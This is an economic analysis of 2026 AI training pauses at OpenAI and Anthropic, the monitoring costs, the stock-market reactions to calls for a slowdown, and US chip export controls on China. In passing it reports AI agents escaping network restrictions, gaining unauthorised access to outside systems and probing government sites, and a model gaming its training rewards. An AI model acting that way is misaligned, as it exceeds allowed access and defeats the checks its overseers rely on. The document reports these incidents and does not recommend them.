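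On 7 August, OpenAI found that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in its internal safety policy. Fortune (2026) points out that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at this level. The company therefore had less freedom over the timing than "voluntary" suggests. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported on 10 August that OpenAI would pause some work on Astra but still planned to release it.

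On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold, while smaller runs continued so that researchers could test new safeguards. The announcement does not mention a halt to pretraining.

The disruption lasted longer than two weeks. Many Astra jobs could not restart until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's safety and alignment work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It gave no dollar figure, and the cost and delays it described came from several weeks of security engineering as well as the pause.

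OpenAI did publish one number. Automated monitors now check its most capable models for dangerous behaviour when they use tools, and this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute that the company monitors. That includes the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning. OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The annual bill depends on that share:

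monitoring cost = total compute spending × share monitored × 20%

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Monitoring a tenth of that compute would add $1 billion a year to its costs, and monitoring a quarter would add $2.5 billion. This is the cost of making training safer, not the cost of stopping it. A ban would probably reduce the cost of monitoring because there would be fewer large runs to monitor.

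### Anthropic's summer halt

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, in incidents made public on 30 July and 4 August. In mid-August the company still said its safeguards made it unnecessary to pause work on its most capable models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Two weeks later, it disclosed that it had paused some work.

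Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company paused outside security tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own security tests. It also paused higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments (sets of tasks with software that scores the model's attempts) for several weeks. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better monitor. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, Anthropic said the pauses gave it time to deploy real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments.

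According to the same post, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the move began in April, so it should not be counted as a cost of the summer pause. Most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their old jobs by early summer, before the incidents became public.

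Even at an assumed $1 million a year each, the 150 engineers in the security drive would cost only about $38 million over three months. The company probably lost more by taking researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning for a time and having product teams stop developing most new features.

Anthropic had already interrupted its training that year over problems with the training itself. In February, it threw away three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model, which had started to game its rewards. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. Three days of all Anthropic's computing for future models cost about $160 million at the average rate for the first half of 2026, and the February run used only part of that computing. Anthropic had to repeat the discarded training. A paused run loses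 time but keeps its progress, so a three-day pause should cost less.

Training often stops for reasons other than a safety pause, as it did in these cases. If Google, Meta or xAI postpones a model because it performs badly or because a data centre is late, the delay is weak evidence of what a ban would cost. A company that holds back a disappointing model gives up little revenue, and a company waiting for chips has none standing idle. A ban would instead hold back strong models and prevent companies from using working chips as planned.

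### OpenAI's September halt

On 20 September, an AI agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and later paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

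The wider halt was probably shorter than eleven days. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the decision came hours after a company disclosure on Friday 25 September. If so, only the affected run stopped for the full eleven days, and the rest stopped for about six.

OpenAI continued its commercial business and held its annual developer conference on 29 September. On 23 October, it announced that it had resumed training its most advanced models, now without internet access, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

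This halt was stricter in one respect than a training ban would normally be, because it also stopped some inference. Fortune (2026) reported in early September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. If all those agents had relied on the halted models, the company would have lost about three-quarters of its research output while the halt lasted. The real loss was probably much smaller, since older models could still do some of the work. Researchers could keep using their agents under a ban that left inference legal.

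### How much compute could have stood idle?

Spending $50 billion a year on compute means spending about $137 million a day. If every chip had stood idle for eleven days, OpenAI would have paid about $1.5 billion for nothing. This is an upper bound, and three adjustments bring it down:

cost of idle compute = daily spending × days × share of compute halted × share of that left idle

| Case | Days | Compute halted | Left idle | Cost |
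|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything stops | 11 | 100% | 100% | $1.5 billion |
| Inference for customers continues | 11 | 50% | 100% | $750 million |
| The wider halt lasts only six days | 6 | 50% | 100% | $410 million |
| Half of research continues, and half of the freed chips find other work | 6 | 25% | 50% | $100 million |

The 50% for research and training is OpenAI's approximate share in 2025. The percentages in the last row are guesses, but the true figure is probably closer to that row than to the first, because OpenAI halted only work on its most capable models and was short of compute for its customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that earlier that month OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month service, because heavy use of Astra was straining its capacity. OpenAI therefore had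 paying customers waiting to use any training chips it could switch to inference.

Some of the compute also went into making the restart safe. OpenAI had its strongest models attack its own training systems to find weaknesses, an effort that its *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes as "high-compute". But other chips may well have stood idle, because reconfiguring a training cluster to serve customers is hardly worthwhile if training might restart within days.

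Even the upper bound is small compared with what OpenAI could lose to monitoring. If OpenAI monitors more than 15% of its compute, it loses more to the 20% overhead in a year than it would to eleven days of complete idleness.

The calculation leaves out the engineers' time and, more importantly, the value of the work the chips would have done. OpenAI owes most of its compute bill whether it trains or not, so a halt adds little to its spending. But the company loses progress that it expected to be worth more than the chips cost. If the halt delays a model, sales that come late or go to a rival could therefore cost OpenAI more than the idle chips did.

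### What happened to releases and revenue?

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, about four weeks after the finding that led it to pause training. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in August that the company still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to The Next Web. Any lost sales would therefore appear months later, and outsiders would need OpenAI's original release schedule to measure them.

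Revenue in the weeks after each pause is a poor measure of what the pause cost, because customers were paying for finished models, which stayed on sale. A halt in training could have reduced sales quickly only by damaging the company's reputation or by taking staff away from its products. The freeze on ChatGPT Pro suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting some of OpenAI's sales in September. If so, moving training chips to inference could have raised revenue during the halt.

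### Anthropic's six-week delay

Of the four delays, only Anthropic's postponed a pretraining run. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it and that the company wanted better security for the model's weights and better alignment (making the model behave as its developers intend). Lotz adds that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

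At the rate of early 2026, Anthropic would spend about $2.3 billion in six weeks on all its computing for future models. The actual loss must be far smaller, because the company postponed one run and could use the chips for experiments, post-training its existing models or serving customers.

The commercial cost depends on when the model reaches customers:

lost revenue = extra revenue per day from the new model × days its release slips

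Anthropic's customers paid it about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026. If the new model would raise that amount by 10%, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $380 million in revenue, some of which Anthropic would have spent on running the model. The loss would be larger if customers left for a rival in the meantime, or if every later model also arrived six weeks late. If Anthropic made up the time in post-training, it might lose nothing. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission, but this general statement includes no figure for the delay.

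It is also unclear how much the delay changed. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. The first reader's doubt is reasonable because Anthropic chose the timing of this delay, whereas security incidents largely set the timing of the earlier pauses. The run has not started, so nobody can yet check whether the gap before Anthropic's next model is longer than usual.

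### From short pauses to a ban

The two summer pauses probably overlapped, so OpenAI and Anthropic each fell less far behind the other than they would have by stopping alone. A third commenter on StanislavKrym's post thinks that safety problems also delayed OpenAI by about six weeks in the autumn. If so, Anthropic's winter delay may have done little more than offset OpenAI's. Because both companies were delayed, the pauses resembled a ban more than they first appear to, although Google, Meta and the Chinese developers were free to keep training.

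Refusing to pause would also have hurt the companies. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety non-profit Fathom, argued that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause, according to Axios. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public and wanted to look responsible. Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers. A ban would not give companies this advantage, because they earn little credit for obeying a law that binds everyone.

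The companies could also end their pauses whenever they liked. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed this flexibility and argued that a developer should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, rather than a fixed number of weeks. The flexibility creates a selection problem for economists, because a company that started losing customers could restart early. The pauses on record are therefore mostly ones that did little harm to the company's business.

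In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI paused some frontier training for about 25 of the 92 days and still released a major model. It told the Associated Press that it expected to "hit pause" again. OpenAI's experience is good evidence that a leading developer can survive a few weeks of partial stoppage. But the pauses were too short to test the two largest costs of a long ban: cancelled orders for chips and data centres, and lost sales if customers stopped paying for a model that would have no successor.

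## How did stock markets react to the prospect of slower AI development?

The pauses of 2026 ended before customers or cloud companies had to act on them, but investors reacted on 14 September, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI backed a slowdown, and on 30 November, when Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run. The market reaction of 27 January 2025 is a useful comparison because investors suddenly expected AI developers to need fewer chips, although nobody had proposed a slowdown.

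### Chip sellers and chip buyers on 14 September

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed with him. Altman added that by pacing "we do not mean 'stopping'", and no company announced any change to its plans (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft Rise While Nvidia Falls*).

On Monday the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index closed down 5.86%, its worst day since 1 July, and all 30 chip companies in it fell, according to *AI“降速”呼声引爆芯片股抛售潮* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界. The wider market fell much less, with the Nasdaq Composite down 0.56% and the S&P 500 down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

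郑's *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026) gives closing prices for Nvidia and other large chip companies, and 金融界's *费城半导体一夜暴跌近6%，AI“减速”吓崩了谁？* (2026) gives them for memory and equipment makers. The Asian figures come from 金融界's *三家AI实验室呼吁放缓模型迭代* (2026), and the hyperscaler figures come from Yicai's *美股收跌* (2026), published minutes after the close.

| Group | Closing moves, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
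| Chip designers | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.77%, Arm −9.74% |
| Memory | Samsung −4.05%, SanDisk −4.98%, Micron −5.25%, Kioxia −6.37%, SK Hynix (US shares) −7.60% |
| Equipment makers | Applied Materials down more than 7%, ASML −7.25%, Lam Research down more than 8%, Teradyne −13.30% |
| Largest outside investor in the sell-off | SoftBank −10.72% |
| Hyperscalers | Alphabet +3.08%, Meta +2.73%, Microsoft +2.03%, Amazon −1.25% |

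Investors took some hours to distinguish the hyperscalers from the chipmakers. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet were all slightly down before the New York market opened (凤凰网, *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌*, 2026). By late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6% (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). All four improved before the close. SoftBank's share price also moved a lot during the day, and the 13% fall reported in some news stories was its low point in early trading (凤凰网, *AI狂潮突遇急刹，亚洲科技股集体下杀*, 2026).

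Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained the split to Roytburg. Chipmakers and specialised cloud companies depend on continued construction. Microsoft, Amazon and Google build data centres because they expect demand to keep growing, and if progress slowed they could stop building and "just digest what they have". Luria compared this to Amazon cutting warehouse construction after the pandemic. Its cash flow surged because it kept using the warehouses it had already built.

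The same effect would leave hyperscalers with more cash after a ban, and shares in three of the four rose on 14 September. Amazon's did not, which is harder to explain. Anthropic rents a great deal of computing from Amazon and might need less of it after a ban, but high oil prices that day may also have weighed on Amazon's shares because of its delivery business.

The falls among suppliers are also consistent with how a halt would spread through the supply chain. Shares in equipment makers, whose orders are the most sensitive to slower growth, fell further than those of most chip designers. Corning and Coherent, which supply optical parts for data centres, lost 13.74% and 12.73%. Nvidia fell the least of any chip company in the table, perhaps because its customers also need its chips for inference.

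### How much of Nvidia's fall came from the slowdown news?

Nvidia lost $176.6 billion of market value on 14 September. With an assumed β of 1.7 against the Nasdaq, its abnormal return was:

−3.36% − 1.7 × (−0.56%) = −2.41%

That is about $127 billion of the loss. A different β changes the answer only modestly.

| Assumed β | Abnormal return | Share of the $177 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −2.80% | $147 billion |
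| 1.7 | −2.41% | $127 billion |
| 2.0 | −2.24% | $118 billion |
| 2.5 | −1.96% | $103 billion |

β would have to be 6 for the market to explain the whole fall. The larger problem is that the slowdown news also moved the Nasdaq itself. If the Nasdaq would otherwise have been flat, the slowdown news cost Nvidia the full $177 billion. If oil and interest rates alone would have pushed it down 1%, the abnormal return is −1.66% and the cost is $87 billion.

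A fall of this size was also not unusual for Nvidia. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 2% a day, it moves 2.4% or more in either direction on nearly one day in four. On 27 August its shares rose 8.74% after a strong revenue forecast, adding $441.5 billion to its market value, two and a half times what it lost on 14 September. The split between companies that sell chips and companies that buy them is therefore better evidence of a reaction to the slowdown than Nvidia's price alone.

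### Oil, interest rates and the days before

Investors had several other reasons to sell. Brent crude rose above $108 a barrel in the morning, according to Roytburg, before settling at $105.68. The yield on 10-year US government bonds reached 5%, and traders put the chance of an interest-rate rise that Wednesday at 88%. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies most.

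Interest rates could account for some of the fall in chip shares, but they should have hurt Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta as well. The cybersecurity companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto and Okta also gained between 12% and 14%, which APA's *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten* (2026) links to worries about the pace of AI development. Amodei had warned of AI systems that could attack the whole internet, so these gains suggest investors were responding to the essay. On Tuesday the S&P 500 fell another 0.52% and the Nasdaq 0.84%, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Closes Down 0.5% as Tech Leads Broad Market Retreat* (2026) attributes those falls to the expected rate rise.

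SoftBank's fall is weak evidence of how investors viewed a slowdown. SoftBank has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year. Xinhua's *Tokyo stocks end mixed as AI slowdown calls weigh* (2026) reports that analysts in Tokyo blamed that news. *SoftBank-Aktie -14%* (2026) notes that SoftBank's shares had risen 22% the week before, so some investors also had recent gains to cash in. Altman gave safety concerns as a reason for the delay, which links it to the calls for a slowdown, but a later listing would make SoftBank wait longer for its money even if OpenAI did not slow its training.

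Debt may have made the falls larger. American investors had borrowed a record $1.5 trillion from their brokers by June, 77% more than 14 months earlier, according to 金融界. When prices drop, brokers can force them to sell, which pushes prices down further than the change in expected profits would justify.

Nvidia's share price was already falling before the essay appeared. 郑 gives a drop of 8.32% over the five trading sessions after 4 September, the last of which was 14 September. The market values in the same article imply a fall of about 5% over the first four. Interest rates may explain that earlier fall, since a report on Friday showed high inflation. But the safety debate also began that week, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused the leading labs of gambling with people's lives. If his resignation moved the price, measuring a single day's price change misses part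 of the effect.

The falls did not last long in the wider market. The chip index rose 3.14% on 17 September (Jiemian, *美股收盘*, 2026), reversing about half of Monday's loss. On 23 September the Nasdaq closed at 26,936 (21世纪经济报道, *谷歌市值一夜跌近9400亿元，美股存储芯片下挫*, 2026), 2.3% higher than before the essay. Too much else happened in those days to say whether investors had changed their minds about a slowdown.

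### Would a slowdown reduce spending on chips?

Analysts disagreed about how the three chief executives' statements would affect spending. According to 金融界, Morgan Stanley thought the statements directly reduced expected long-run demand for training compute, and that graphics chips and high-bandwidth memory would suffer most. Bernstein, a research firm, replied that slower development would not necessarily mean less investment in compute.

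Technology analyst Dan Ives argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta, software companies and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China would not slow down. He noted that the Chinese developer Z.ai had raised another $5 billion that weekend. On this view, purchases by other companies would sustain total demand for chips.

Luria doubted that a slowdown had begun. He thought either everyone would race ahead or everyone would agree to slow, and the labs had not announced a moratorium on training. "Until they say that, they're not actually slowing down", he told Roytburg. 信報's *美股走勢丨市場憂AI投資熱降溫 道指挫近300點* reports that Mohit Kumar of the investment bank Jefferies expected safety rules to steer AI without really delaying it.

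Ives and Luria were partly describing different events. Ives's argument applies to a voluntary pause by two companies. An American ban would also stop Meta from training a larger model, so only developers abroad could replace the lost orders, and US export controls limit what Chinese developers can buy. Luria's account, in which hyperscalers stop building, is therefore the better guide to the effects of a ban.

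Timothy Arcuri of the bank UBS took a middle position. He did not expect a massive slowdown, because the leading labs had recently launched large new infrastructure projects, but he called the debate a new and considerable risk for chip companies. According to APA's account of his view, investors' forecasts already assumed that data-centre construction would go very well. Chip shares could therefore fall sharply if spending merely grew more slowly than investors had hoped.

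### Why did Anthropic's shares rise when it delayed its next model?

On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, its shares closed up 15.86% at $106.45. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, an article on the South Korean site iNews24, puts the gain in market value at $190 billion. (The 12% rise reported in Europa Press' *EEUU.- Anthropic sube un 12% en Bolsa ante el aplazamiento* (2026) was from earlier in the day.) Chip shares also rose, with Nvidia up 1.37%, Broadcom 3.83%, Micron 6.73% and the chip index 2.74%.

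The Nasdaq rose 1.45%, so with a β of 1.7 the market accounts for only about 2.5 points of Anthropic's rise, and even a β of 3 would leave 11.5 points unexplained. But nobody could estimate Anthropic's β with any confidence, because the company had listed on 19 November and had traded for only six days before the rise.

The direct effects of the delay are far too small to explain the rise. The $190 billion gain was 500 times the $380 million in sales that a six-week delay might cost. Either investors changed their view of Anthropic's long-term prospects or they were reacting to something else.

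One possible explanation for Anthropic's rise is trust. 정 reports a view in the market that stronger safety measures had made the company more credible. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the delay came as Anthropic faced mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Large customers may prefer a supplier that seems unlikely to cause a disaster or provoke a harsh law. Trust could hardly explain Micron's rise, however, since Micron sells memory to the whole industry.

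Investors may also have felt relief. After two months of talk about slowing down, the delay was short, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that it covered only pretraining, not Anthropic's other research. In the same essay, Amodei rejected a general halt. Relief would fit the rise in chip shares better than trust does, but this explanation requires that investors had feared something worse, and there is no direct evidence that they did.

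정 also suggests that bargain hunters bought Anthropic shares after they fell below their initial offer price of $83. They closed at $81.91 on 24 November, according to 정's *젠슨 황 효과 하루만에 꺾여...나스닥 1.5% ↓ 필반 7.88% ↓* (2026). But the size of the rise on 30 November implies that the previous close was about $91.90, already 11% above the offer price, so the shares were less of a bargain than they had been the week before.

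Unrelated news is at least as plausible an explanation. Reuters reported on the same day that Anthropic had found weaknesses in encryption designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. Cybersecurity shares jumped, with Cloudflare up 11.9% and Palo Alto up 10.1%. A discovery like this would also have shown investors how capable Anthropic's models were. Minute-by-minute prices could help separate the two effects if Reuters and Amodei published at different times.

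November had also been an erratic month for AI shares. Nvidia lost 13% in the week to 13 November, its sixth weekly fall in a row, according to TMTPost's *美股收评* (2026). It then rose 31.5% on 23 November, when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, returned, and fell 5.86% the next day. Nobody called for a slowdown on 24 November, yet the chip index lost 7.88%, more than on 14 September. The 30 November rise shows that a short delay need not hurt a company's shares, but with swings this large it is poor evidence that delays help them.

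### The DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, investors sold chip shares because AI development seemed to have become cheaper. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that came close to OpenAI's best, and had said that the final training run for R1's base model cost less than $6 million. If good models needed so little computing, developers might need fewer chips.

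Nvidia fell 17% and lost nearly $600 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any American company. The Nasdaq fell about 3.1%, so with the same β of 1.7, Nvidia's abnormal return was −11.7%, or roughly $400 billion. In percentage terms, that is almost five times the abnormal return for September 2026. Chip buyers benefited less clearly than they did later. Meta rose about 2%, but Microsoft fell about 2% and Alphabet about 4%, perhaps because a cheap rival also threatened their AI products.

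Investors reacted more strongly to DeepSeek than to the slowdown proposed in September 2026, which is not surprising, because DeepSeek's model was already available and the proposal might come to nothing. They also wrongly expected DeepSeek's efficiency to reduce AI spending. Nvidia's shares regained about 9% the day after the DeepSeek sell-off, and AI capital expenditure approached $1 trillion a year in 2026. Developers spent the savings from better methods on more ambitious models and more inference. A ban would still let them spend more on inference, but it would stop them from training the larger models.

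DeepSeek's breakthrough gave people who use AI a good model at a lower price, whereas a training ban would deprive them of better models. Investors would sell Nvidia shares in both cases because they would expect the company to sell fewer chips. A fall in chip shares therefore cannot show whether the rest of the economy has gained or lost.

### From a share price to the cost of a ban

On 14 September, the abnormal return was −2.4% for Nvidia and −4.9% for the chip index. If investors reacted only to the slowdown news, inferring the loss they expected from a slowdown requires knowing how much more likely they thought it had become.

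| Rise in the chance of a serious slowdown | Implied loss of value for Nvidia | Implied loss for the chip index |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 48% | 98% |
| 10 points | 24% | 49% |
| 20 points | 12% | 25% |

The top row is hardly believable for the chip index, because its companies would still sell chips for inference, phones and cars. So either investors raised their estimate of the chance of a slowdown by much more than 5 percentage points, or interest rates and forced selling caused part of the fall. A drop of about a quarter in Nvidia's share price would be in line with the main direct-demand estimate, in which a ban removes about a quarter of orders. But that may be a coincidence, since a share price depends on decades of profits and the estimate covers one year of orders.

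Even these figures do not measure the market's reaction to a legal ban. Amodei and Altman were proposing a slower pace, and Trump and the Speaker of the House rejected a compulsory slowdown the day before markets opened. Over the weekend, a voluntary slowdown may have become more likely and a ban less likely, and Monday's prices would reflect both changes.

Even a reliable figure for shareholders' losses would not measure the cost to society. Part of Nvidia's loss was a gain for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. Businesses that would miss out on better models do not lose market value equal to the full benefit of those models, because competition would have forced them to pass much of it on to their customers. Share prices also leave out most of the lost wages of construction workers and most of the harm that slower development might prevent.

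If a ban passed, however, share prices would move much more than they did in September. Hopes for AI were the main reason shares rose over the past year, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). If the slowdown became 10 percentage points more likely on 14 September, and a ban would be equally damaging, then the certainty of a ban would move prices up to nine times as far as they moved that day. Chip companies would then lose close to half their value, and American households, whose spending has risen with their share portfolios, would probably cut back.

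## What did chip export controls do to Chinese AI developers?

Chinese AI developers have had to work with scarcer computing since October 2022, when the United States began restricting the chips they could buy. Their experience is more direct evidence of its effects than share prices, which reflect what investors expect. The controls have lasted four years and affected a whole national industry, so they are also better evidence than a two-week pause. But the evidence is hard to interpret because some restricted chips still reached China, the rules changed almost every year, and the Chinese government added its own limits from 2025.

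### The rules since October 2022

The US Commerce Department's rule of October 2022 restricted AI chips by how fast they calculate and how fast they exchange data with other chips. It blocked Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training, and the newer H100. Nvidia responded by designing the A800 and H800 for China. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, these chips calculated about as fast as the originals, but slower connections between chips kept them within the rule.

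In October 2023 the US Commerce Department blocked exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips to China and set a much stricter limit on the arithmetic speed of exported chips. Nvidia's next design for China, the H20, had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200 but very fast memory. Training depends mainly on arithmetic speed. During inference, when a model answers a user, it must read its weights from memory for each token it writes, so memory speed often matters more. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 for inference. For about a year and a half, US rules therefore came close to restricting training but not inference.

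| Nvidia chip | When China could buy it | Units bought (estimate) | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| A800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | October 2022 to October 2023 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | After October 2023, until April 2025 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machinery, to limit what Chinese firms could build domestically. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not repeal most of it until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

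The Trump administration halted H20 chip sales to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Sales did not recover, because China then restricted H20 imports itself (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026).

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has more than six times the processing power of the H20. The chips had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. In July 2026 a US commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, after China began issuing import licences case by case. Each company's US licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but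 most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

Nvidia's licensed chip sales to China were $2.4 billion in the third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On 17 November the company said it had stopped shipping these chips. Jensen Huang, who had arranged the H200 sales with Trump, had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive the week before. Before the halt, China had been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The article cites Georgetown researcher Jacob Feldgoise's view that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips.

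The latest US rule aims to stop Chinese companies from getting round the controls by renting computers abroad. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) announced it in mid-November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. The department also began requiring licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

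"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s, which would need just over a year to perform 10²⁵ training operations.

In December 2026, Chinese developers cannot legally import Nvidia's current chips, and Nvidia is not selling them the older H200. Any import also needs Beijing's approval, and large rentals abroad need a US licence.

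### How a shortage of chips affects a developer

The most direct effect is on the length of a training run:

time = training operations ÷ (number of chips × useful operations per chip per second)

With a quarter as many chips, a developer must wait four times as long or train a smaller model. It can also run only a quarter as many experiments beforehand, unless it makes them smaller. Experiments use most of a typical lab's research compute, so much of the harm from a shortage can come before the final training run begins, because researchers are less sure which design to scale up.

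AI labs use the same chips to serve users and to do research. Suppose a lab has 100,000 H100 equivalents and uses half of them to serve users. If demand grows by 60%, serving everyone takes 80,000 and leaves 20,000 for research instead of 50,000. An American lab would rent another 30,000, but a Chinese lab that can't has to slow its research, limit its users or charge them more.

Chinese developers also pay more for compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and assumes that Huawei's best 2026 chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs about $20,000. At those prices, a dollar spent on the Nvidia chip buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as a dollar spent on the Huawei chip, but about the same memory speed, so the extra cost falls mainly on training. Nvidia chips smuggled into China can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price.

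Chinese developers can partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimates that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, which would use more electricity and be harder to coordinate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and badly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for several years.

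Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In its technical report on a later model, V3.2, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower general knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to having used less computation in training. A Huawei executive claimed in August 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the US curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. DeepSeek's account is more credible because Huawei sells replacements for the restricted chips.

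### Stockpiles, rented computers and Chinese chips

ChinaTalk added up the compute that Chinese companies had obtained by about the start of 2026.

| Source | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases of foreign chips | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Computers rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
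| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk analyst worked backwards from what China's models would need and also got about 2.8 million, but he says he relied on a lot of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong. Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling is higher, at 660,000.

If the table is right, the controls failed to stop Chinese companies from getting more than half of their compute through smuggling and foreign rentals. Rentals alone account for over a third, so the November rule could matter more than any chip ban since 2023 if the United States enforces it.

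Chinese developers seem able to use rented computers abroad for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in communicating over long distances. The chips in a training run must exchange data quickly with each other, but they can all sit in one Malaysian building while researchers in Beijing send instructions and collect results. Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a more plausible obstacle. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which have never been legal to export to China. It quotes a lawyer who thinks the training may have taken place in foreign data centres.

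Stockpiles delayed the effects of the controls on developers and chipmakers. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, had about 10,000 A100s before the first rule. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* notes that algorithmic trading firms often run their own data centres, so DeepSeek also inherited people who knew how to get the most out of hardware. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and processor wafers in 2024 and 2025. Its main 2025 chip contained processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

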